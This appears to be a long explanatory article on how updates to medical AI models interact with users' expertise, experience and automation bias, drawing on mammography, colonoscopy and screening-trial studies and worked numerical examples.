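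Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, and 40% when they miss the same ones. AI reviewers seem to resemble one another more than people do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that when AI systems and scientists reviewed papers from the *Nature* family of journals, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Reviewers who notice the same things don't necessarily miss the same things, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers' checks are independent.

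An update adds a risk when the same language model both writes and reviews code. If the new version misapplies a rule that the old one applied correctly, it may write faulty code and then approve it. Keeping the old version as the reviewer would avoid this, at least for errors the update introduced.

Human checkers can also miss errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people may miss mistakes in AI-generated research because the mistakes don't resemble human ones, training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, and reviewers are under pressure to get through a lot of it. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, cited in *VArify* (2026), even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams. Adding reviewers may not solve this if they share the same habits. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias*,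 people who label images and encounter equally few abnormal cells tend to miss the same ones, so combining their judgements does not remove the error.

### When two versions disagree

A disagreement between the old and updated models is easy to settle if the person can check both answers. Without a check, the person faces what Hatherley calls update opacity, where even an expert who inspects the system can't say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same inputs. This differs from the more familiar difficulty of understanding why a model gives a particular output, because it concerns the relation between versions. It can also arise when both versions are in use at the same time, if two hospitals update their copies of a system separately and a doctor works at both.

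Hatherley considers the problem most acute for users who knew the old version well and had confidence in it, because the updated model may not behave as they expect. They may take longer to relearn when to rely on it. Some may defer to the system because they are mentally exhausted, or assume that the latest version must be right. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

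One objection is that human experts also change their advice, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a person can explain a change of mind when asked, and that small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A model may also affect millions of decisions at once. He grants that unexplained changes made by people cause trouble too, as when hospitals kept revising their rules on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

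Most existing remedies for opaque models do little about updates. Software that explains a model's outputs usually describes only the current version, and because it approximates the model's reasoning, its explanation may be reassuring but wrong. Developers can publish a summary of a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they often don't revise it after an update, and it may be too general to help with a particular patient. Tests of the updated model's accuracy don't measure how well it will work with its users.

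Hatherley discusses remedies aimed at the update itself. A "bi-factual" explanation would show why the old version gave one patient a certain diagnosis and the new version gave a similar patient a different one. It would still be an approximation, and would give busy doctors more to read. An "update card" could list changes in the model's accuracy, biases and known weaknesses, but developers could hardly keep it current if they updated the model every other day. A high compatibility score would mean fewer disagreements, but developers can't calculate it reliably for conditions such as sepsis, where they often don't know which answers were right.

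Hatherley thinks that, until better remedies exist, the best choice for high-stakes decisions may often be a model simple enough for people to follow its reasoning. Critics say such models are less accurate, though researchers dispute how often this is true. Fok and Weld's argument also suggests that following a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether its answer is right. A doctor who saw that the new version treats a patient as high-risk from the age of 70 instead of 75 would know exactly why the two versions disagree about a 72-year-old, but not which one was right about this patient.

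A doctor can use disagreements between the old and updated models to find the cases she should check herself. In the version of the readmission example where the update corrects 50 errors and introduces 20 per 1,000 patients, the models disagree about 70 patients, including all 20 with new errors. If the hospital kept the old model running and marked those 70 cases, a doctor who always followed the update would be right about 50 of them. One who ignored both predictions and was right 90% of the time would be right about 63. But the marked patients may be unusually hard to judge, and if her own accuracy on them fell below 71%, she would do better to follow the update.

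## Expertise in the task and experience with the model

People may call someone an expert user because she is good at the task or because she has used the model for a long time, but an update affects the two kinds of knowledge differently. A doctor needs to be good at judging patients to overrule either version of a model, and long use of the model doesn't improve that skill. The skill is as useful after an update as before, whereas her experience with the model can do harm if she goes on trusting it in cases where it now fails.

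Expertise in the task and experience with the model often grow together, since a doctor who spends ten years on the same ward sees many patients and many predictions. But a specialist who has just changed hospitals may never have used the new hospital's model, and a clerk who has processed its predictions for years may know how the model tends to behave without being able to assess a patient.

### How far task expertise protects

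*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
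|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. They still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

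The last column gives a rough estimate of the effect of an update that turns a right suggestion into a wrong one. An inexperienced radiologist would lose about 0.60 correct grades on average, and a very experienced one about 0.37. These figures assume that the images with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how well they would have graded the same images without one.

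By the same reasoning, a corrected error would add about 0.60 correct grades for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for the very experienced ones. Task expertise therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of an update. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes a similar point about junior doctors, who gain the most from correct advice and are also the most easily misled. But the pattern has exceptions, such as the emergency medicine specialists in that study, who improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with the AI's help.

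Experts can also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right diagnosis, even though the AI agreed with it.

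### False alarms and missed findings

In a small experiment on brain scans, experience gave stronger protection than it did in the mammography study. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

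Inexperienced radiologists were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. However, each group had only three people. The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists find 100% of the aneurysms, up from 69%.

The experiment concerned false alarms, and experts may be less able to resist an AI when it misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which ten people read mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On images where the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy images where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly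 cleared more with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

A false alarm marks a place that an expert can examine and dismiss. When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a closer look, and in eye-tracking data, readers paid slightly less attention to those images than they had without AI. An update that adds misses may therefore be more dangerous to expert users than one that adds the same number of false alarms. This is an inference, since neither study included an update and the article doesn't compare readers by experience.

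People who spot an AI model's error may still make the wrong decision. Two radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the plan to fit the estimate.

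Studies vary widely in how often professionals follow wrong advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and followed right advice more than wrong advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying skin images, while the nurses judged short descriptions of primary care cases, so the difference may come from the task as much as from expertise.

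General knowledge about AI is a poor substitute for expertise in the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

### Four kinds of user

The mammography results can be used to estimate how expertise and experience with a tool combine when the tool is updated. The update in the readmission example corrects 50 errors and adds 20 new ones per 1,000 patients. People with long experience of the old version rely on the tool as unevenly as the doctor in that example, following 95% of its predictions where the new errors fall and 30% where the corrections fall. People new to the tool don't know where it fails, so they follow 80% of its predictions everywhere.

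For someone with little task expertise, who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, these percentages are also the average effect of each new or corrected error. For an expert, suppose the effect is 0.6 times as large, which is roughly the ratio between the effects on very experienced and inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study.

| Task expertise | Experience with the old version | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change per 1,000 patients |
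|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Long | 50 × 0.30 = 15 | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | −4 |
| High | Long | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 | −2.4 |
| Little | None | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 20 × 0.80 = 16 | +24 |
| High | None | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 | +14.4 |

In this example, expertise in the task makes the change smaller, while experience with the model determines whether it is a gain or a loss. The reliance rates are invented, and the ratio of 0.6 may not apply equally to new and corrected errors. If an expert caught new errors more easily than she noticed corrections, she could gain from the update even after long use of the old version.

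People with little task expertise and long experience with the tool are the most at risk from an update. They know when the old version failed but can't recognise a new error by looking at the case. The workers in the assembly-line game were in this position, and their scores fell after the update. None of the other three combinations has direct evidence from an update.

The doctor in the readmission example has both task expertise and experience with the tool. She might catch some of the new errors if she examined every elderly patient herself, but she has learned that she doesn't need to, so her expertise protects her only when she still uses it. This is an inference from the example and from the experiments in which experts followed wrong advice. Nobody has tested such a doctor before and after a real update.

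Someone with neither expertise in the task nor experience with the model has no habits for an update to disrupt, and benefits most from the model's higher accuracy. They may still make more mistakes than anyone else because they follow most of the model's remaining errors, but the update doesn't cause this. An expert who is new to the model is best protected against each error but has less to gain from each correction. Both conclusions follow from the arithmetic and haven't been tested.

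A developer who tests an updated model on people who never used the old one would therefore see a benefit in either case and miss the harm to existing users. To find that harm, the developer would need to recruit people who had worked with the old version long enough to learn where it failed.

### Experts and first impressions

Task experts can recognise a model's errors, so their trust depends more on which errors they see first. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, using 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. A simulated AI system named the animal in each photograph, correctly for 19 and wrongly for 21. Of the 111 participants whose results counted, about half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The others knew little or nothing about it.

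Some participants saw all the right names first and then all the wrong ones, while others saw them in the opposite order. They rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The order significantly affected the experts' average trust but not the novices'. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy whichever order they saw.

Seeing the right names first is like using a reliable model that becomes useless after an update. The experts noticed the change, and 21 of 28 said their trust started high and then fell. Novices' trust changed much less, probably because they couldn't tell that the later names were wrong.

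In the opposite order, the system made mistakes first and was then always right, as if an update had corrected every error. Only 8 of 27 experts said their trust had risen slightly, while 11 said they had not trusted the system at all and another 5 said their trust had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". An expert may therefore see that an update has fixed a model and still distrust it.

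A few new errors in the first week could have a similar effect on an expert who starts using a model just after an update. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing new users examples of right and wrong outputs at the start so that they don't judge a system by an unlucky first sample. Their participants made no decisions based on the system's answers, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance. A real update would rarely turn a model from always right to always wrong, and experts might take much longer to notice a smaller change.

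### When only the explanations change

An update can also change the reasons a model gives while leaving its answers the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) examined how people respond to such a change and whether their response depends on how well they know the subject. Participants recruited online made 30 decisions in two phases of 15. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and the two features that had contributed most to it, and then made a final decision. They never learned which answers were right.

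Between the phases, the researchers told participants that the model was being updated. One group then received a version that highlighted the same two features as the old model would have. For the second group, usually only one feature matched, and for the third, usually neither did. All three groups saw the same cases and the same answers from the model.

In the first experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In two others, participants predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Most people have some ideas about this. In the researchers' survey of 184 people, respondents considered income, credit score and the size of the loan important, but saw little relevance in the borrower's home state or the month when the loan began.

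In one loan experiment, the update moved the model's explanations from features that people considered irrelevant towards ones they considered important. In the other experiment, the update did the reverse. The table compares the group whose explanations changed most with the group whose explanations stayed the same. Changes in trust are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Updated explanations | Adoption of the model's answers | Stated trust |
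|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | Different | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Loans | 394 | Closer to people's own ideas | No reliable change | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) |
| Loans | 412 | Further from people's own ideas | No reliable change | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |

The intervals for both loan experiments just included zero. The effect on trust was clearer among people who had learned how the old model worked. It was +0.52 in the first loan experiment and −0.52 in the second, and both intervals excluded zero. Satisfaction with the model rose and fell with trust.

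Among participants who had understood the old model, Wang and Yin also found that those who saw a larger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate, perhaps because they assumed that updates bring improvements. In the loan experiments, those who felt that the explanations had moved closer to their own knowledge also adopted more of the model's answers. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers could randomly assign the explanations but not people's opinions of them.

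Participants also learned less about the model from using it than the researchers had hoped. The researchers chose the first 15 cases so that participants would see the same three patterns repeatedly, then asked one question about each pattern. In each experiment, fewer than 30% of participants answered all three correctly. People may use a model for some time without learning much about how it works, which would leave them with less to unlearn after an update.

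The researchers selected cases on which the old model and every updated version gave the same answer, so the experiments contained no new errors and can't show how people deal with them. The results also can't show whether an expert would take a strange explanation as a sign of a new error. The participants in the loan experiments had everyday knowledge rather than professional expertise, and Wang and Yin caution that people with real expertise or more at stake might respond differently.

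The results suggest a risk for people who know something about the task. The model seemed more trustworthy after an update made its explanations more sensible, although its answers were no better than those the other groups received. If an updated model explained its new errors just as sensibly, users might take longer to suspect them.

### Skill lost while the old version worked

Task expertise can also fade if people let a model do work they used to do themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

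Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how well experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it in other examinations. Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI was 22.4%, according to Sánchez, which is about a fifth lower.

The comparison was observational, so the rate may have fallen for reasons other than a loss of skill. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas than the earlier ones. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than as proof, because a single before-and-after study can't rule out such differences.

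A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

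| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results without AI differed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than at the start and three less often. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. The inexperienced doctors may also have improved with practice during the trial, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

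Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because they measured skill at different times. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore disappear once people work without AI again. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, so they may have kept searching as carefully as before.

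Some evidence suggests that working with AI builds skill rather than eroding it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. However, the comparison was retrospective and included only six doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

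If users do lose skill, each new error by the model does more harm. In the earlier example, a doctor is right 90% of the time alone and follows 95% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones, so each new error reduces her correct decisions by about 0.37 on average. If her own accuracy falls to 80%, the reduction grows to 0.43. If she also becomes worse at recognising wrong predictions and follows half of them, it grows to 0.59.

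She might not notice the decline before the update, because the old version would usually give her the right answer in the cases she had stopped practising. An update can introduce new errors in those same cases, and she is likely to follow them. Nobody has yet measured whether skill fades most in the cases that people leave to a model, but if it does, users would be least able to catch an update's errors where they most need to.

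Withdrawing a faulty update wouldn't fully solve the problem if the hospital had no older version to return to. Its doctors would have to work alone, possibly less well than before they started using the model. A hospital could check for this decline in advance by occasionally having its doctors decide some cases without the model and recording how often they were right. These cases would also give the doctors practice, and should include the kinds of patients for whom the doctors normally follow the model.

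## Whether the model decides, advises or double-checks

A hospital has little control over the errors a developer's update introduces, but it can choose what its staff do with the model's output, and that choice affects whether a new error reaches patients. Breast screening is a good example because researchers have tried similar models there in several roles. Women without symptoms have mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and radiologists either clear each woman or recall her for more tests. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination. A model can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm about a healthy woman.

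### Five roles

| What the model does | Effect of a new miss | Effect of a new false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the case | The woman goes home with an undetected cancer | A healthy woman has needless tests |
| Selects which cases a person sees | Nobody looks at the images, so the cancer stays undetected | A radiologist looks at the images and can clear her |
| Advises before the person judges | The radiologist may look less closely | The radiologist examines a harmless spot and may recall her |
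| Advises after the person has judged | The radiologist may abandon a right finding | The radiologist may recall a woman she had rightly cleared |
| Only raises an alarm after the person has cleared a case | The radiologist's own judgement stands | The radiologist looks again and may recall her |

A model has a decisive role when it decides or selects cases, and it acts as a double-check when it gives advice or raises alarms after the person has made a judgement. Advice that comes first falls between the two, because the person still judges every case, but no longer independently.

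Alarms are safer than a full second opinion in one respect. An alarm appears only if the radiologist has cleared a woman whom the model rates as suspicious, so if the update makes the model miss a cancer that the radiologist has already found, the error can't lead the radiologist to dismiss it.

### The roles in numbers

Suppose that, in one group of patients, a radiologist working alone misses 10% of cancers and the model misses 20%. An update raises the model's miss rate in that group to 60%, perhaps while improving its results for everyone else. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the radiologist and the model make mistakes independently.

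| What the model does | Cancers missed before the update | Cancers missed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the radiologist works alone) | 10% | 10% |
| Decides the case | 20% | 60% |
| Selects which cases she sees | 28% | 64% |
| Advises before she judges | 8% | 14% |
| Advises after she has judged | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Only raises alarms | 2% | 6% |
| Only raises alarms, and she has grown careless | 4% | 12% |

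When the model selects the cases the radiologist sees, her misses add to the model's. After the update, she never sees 60% of the cancers and overlooks a tenth of the other 40%, so 64% go undetected. When the model only raises alarms, a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. This happens for 10% × 20% = 2% of cancers before the update and 10% × 60% = 6% afterwards.

The two rows for advice need further assumptions. When the advice comes first, the radiologist misses 20% of the cancers that the model fails to mark and 5% of those it marks. The 20% is double her usual rate, in line with the mammography study described by AuntMinnie. When the advice comes afterwards, she accepts every cancer the model marks, but abandons one in ten of her own correct findings when the model doesn't mark them. These account for 5.4 of the 11.4 percentage points.

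As long as the radiologist stays careful, she and the alarm system still miss fewer cancers after the update than she would alone. Her reliance in the earlier condition for harm would be only 10%, because the model's answer affects the outcome only for the cancers she misses herself.

But suppose that years with a good model have made her careless, and she now misses 20% of cancers on her own. With the old version, the team still misses only 4%, so nobody has much reason to notice. After the update, the team misses 12%, which is worse than she did alone when she was careful. Her own miss rate could have risen to 50% with the old version before the team did worse than she once did alone, but the limit with the updated version is about 17%.

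False alarms follow a different pattern. Suppose the radiologist wrongly recalls 2% of healthy women, and an update raises the model's false alarms from 5% to 15%. If the model decides, needless recalls rise from 5% to 15%. If it selects the cases she reads, they rise only from 0.1% to 0.3%, because a healthy woman is recalled only if both are wrong about her. If it raises alarms about women she has cleared, she has to look again at 147 of every 1,000 healthy women instead of 49. If she dismisses nine in ten of those alarms, needless recalls rise from about 2.5% to 3.5%, and much of the added burden is the time she spends looking again.

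### Shared blind spots

A radiologist and a model looking at the same images are unlikely to make mistakes independently, since a faint tumour may be hard for both to see. The value of a double-check depends on how the model performs on the cancers that the person misses:

team's misses = person's misses × share of those that the model also misses

In the example with a careful radiologist, the share of her missed cancers that the model also missed rose from 20% to 60%. If both versions of the model had all of her blind spots, the share would be 100% for both, and the update couldn't make the double-check worse because it would never have found anything she missed. If all the new misses were cancers that she finds herself, the share would stay at 20% and the update would do no harm.

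An update can even make the model more accurate but useless as a double-check. Suppose the updated model misses only 10% of cancers, half as many as before, but they are the same 10% that the radiologist misses. The team's misses then rise from 2% to 10%. Testing the model alone would show an improvement, so to find the problem, the hospital would have to test the update on cancers that its radiologists had missed.

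### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

People often give too much weight to the first opinion they encounter, a tendency known as anchoring. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied it in *First Impressions*, using AI summaries of Amazon customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or customers' reviews, and again after seeing the other.

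AI summaries influenced participants more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. People may therefore be poor judges of how much early advice affects them.

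The experiment gives only indirect support for showing a doctor the model's output last. It asked for opinions about a dog leash, which can't be correct or incorrect, and every participant gave a first rating before seeing either source.

Recording a judgement before seeing an AI's advice doesn't always protect people when the advice is wrong. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments all did this, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answers.

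### Two screening studies

MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden, used AI in several roles. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score before they looked at the images. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the researchers told radiologists to turn these marks on only at the end of their reading.

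The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and called this a "beneficial bias". They meant a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high score to make radiologists less likely to overlook a cancer.

This arrangement could make it more dangerous for an updated model to miss a cancer that the old one caught. If an update lowered the score of a woman with cancer from 10 to 5, she would lose the second radiologist and the marks on her images, and the remaining radiologist would have a reason to expect no cancer before reading them. If an update raised a healthy woman's score to 10, a second radiologist would read her images, and both radiologists would be more inclined to recall her.

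*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women in Germany. Two radiologists still read every examination. The AI software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and radiologists saw this tag before reading. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

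| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Whether one or two radiologists read the images | Nothing |
| What radiologists see before judging | Risk score | "Normal" tag on 57% of examinations |
| What they see afterwards | Marks, for scores of 8 or more | Alert, if they cleared a highly suspicious examination |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
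| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |

In both studies, the increase in cancers found was statistically significant and the difference in recalls was not. PRAIM's figures depend on statistical adjustment because radiologists chose when to use the AI software.

PRAIM provides the clearest evidence that a double-check can work. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the software's 2,233 alerts, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist reading the same examination might have found some of them.

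MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, from 93 cancers to 82, but Gommers and colleagues' confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that screening with AI met its standard of being no more than 20% worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

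Screening found 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Most of that difference comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm.

Neither study tests an update. MASAI used a single version of Transpara, 1.7.0. The developer of PRAIM's software updated its AI models three times during the study, but the main results combine all versions, so an update could have introduced errors that don't show in the averages.

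Such trials may also be too slow to guide decisions about updates. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026, more than a year after hospitals could get version 2.1 of Transpara. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes trials like this as expensive and poorly suited to following small software updates, and discusses monitoring new versions on fixed sets of test images instead.

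### An update to the software used in MASAI

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI, and the researchers knew which women had later received a cancer diagnosis. Across all cancers, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The table shows which cancers received the top score of 10.

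| | Top score from both versions | Only from the new version | Only from the old version | From neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 | 737 |
| Interval cancers | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 | 200 |

If the top score counts as detecting a cancer, the compatibility score is 0.98 for cancers found at screening and 0.73 for interval cancers, which screening had missed. The update improved the model mainly on cancers that radiologists had already found. Among interval cancers, the model began detecting about as many as it stopped detecting.

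A model that decided cases by itself would therefore find 46 more cancers after the update, but one that only raised alarms after two radiologists had cleared a woman would gain almost nothing. Both radiologists had judged the images normal for 20 of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, so the old version could have provided the only warning for those 20.

In MASAI's arrangement, the update would probably do more good than harm. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 would gain a second radiologist's reading and 11 would lose one. In 23 of those 58 cases, one of the two radiologists had judged the images normal, so a second reading could have mattered.

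These results concern the model's scores, not the decisions radiologists made with them. About one in ten examinations received the top score, so a radiologist might have dismissed that score even when the woman had cancer. Some interval cancers leave no visible sign at screening, and Larsen and colleagues cite estimates that radiologists could have found about 20% to 30% of all interval cancers earlier. They did not check whether the model had marked the right place.

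The update also gave more healthy women the top score, about 11,800 instead of 11,200. Among the 3,071 whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, the number with the top score rose from 774 to 963. Radiologists who saw the new scores before reading the images might therefore be encouraged more often to make the same needless recalls.

### How a double-check becomes decisive

A double-check protects against new misses only if people judge each case as carefully as they would without it. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert. Normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI. But the software encouraged speed by offering a separate list of normal-tagged examinations, which radiologists could read one after another.

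Radiologists in the AI group may also have missed more cancers in examinations tagged normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where both radiologists used ordinary software, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000.

However, radiologists in PRAIM sent about 5% of normal-tagged examinations for joint discussion in both groups, and recalled slightly more women when using AI (12 per 1,000) than without it (11 per 1,000). This doesn't suggest that they were simply approving whatever the model had tagged as normal. The number of cancers was small and women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so we can't tell from PRAIM whether the tag made radiologists careless.

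Users can change a model's role without anyone planning it. Some radiologists read normal-tagged examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. As a result, they saw the model's normal tags but not its alerts about suspicious examinations. In the comparison group, 3,140 examinations met the threshold for an alert, but nobody saw an alert.

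Trust can also grow during a trial. According to Sánchez, MASAI's interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a relative increase of about 20%. The increase for the whole trial was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more as they saw it succeed. The difference between 20% and 29% could also be due to chance. If trust did grow, it helped while the version stayed the same, but it could make radiologists more likely to accept an updated version's misses.

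Hospitals can give the model a more decisive role by having fewer people read the images. In the MASAI trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group. If a hospital adopted this arrangement, then went back to two radiologists after a bad update, it would need about 79% more readings.

The next step is for radiologists to leave some examinations unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. The AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, with 15% fewer recalls. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* describes a Spanish trial, AITIC, in which Transpara alone cleared low-risk examinations. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%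 without negative clinical effects. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, so it has an interest in the result.

These results make a reasonable case for giving the tested version a decisive role, but an update could weaken that case. If it raised the share of PRAIM's cancers tagged as normal from 1.2% to 5%, no radiologist would look at the images of about 84 women with cancer. Radiologists who still read every examination have some chance of finding those cancers, even at 16 seconds per reading.

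A hospital can check whether its radiologists are becoming less careful in routine work by having them record a judgement before they see the model's output, then comparing these first judgements with later diagnoses. It can also hide the output from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI's results. Examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. Hiding the output prevents the model from influencing a particular reading, but radiologists who know that the model will check their work afterwards could still become less careful.

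### Alarms that people ignore

False alarms can cause the opposite problem, because people may start to ignore a double-check that is often wrong. In the invented example, the radiologist acts on every correct alarm, and the team misses 2% of cancers before the update and 6% afterwards. If she ignored half of the correct alarms, the team would miss 6% before and 8% afterwards. If she ignored all of them, it would miss 10% both times, the same as she does alone. A careful person who ignores the model therefore loses its help, but its misses do no further harm. Someone who has grown careless and also ignores half of the correct alarms would miss 16% after the update.

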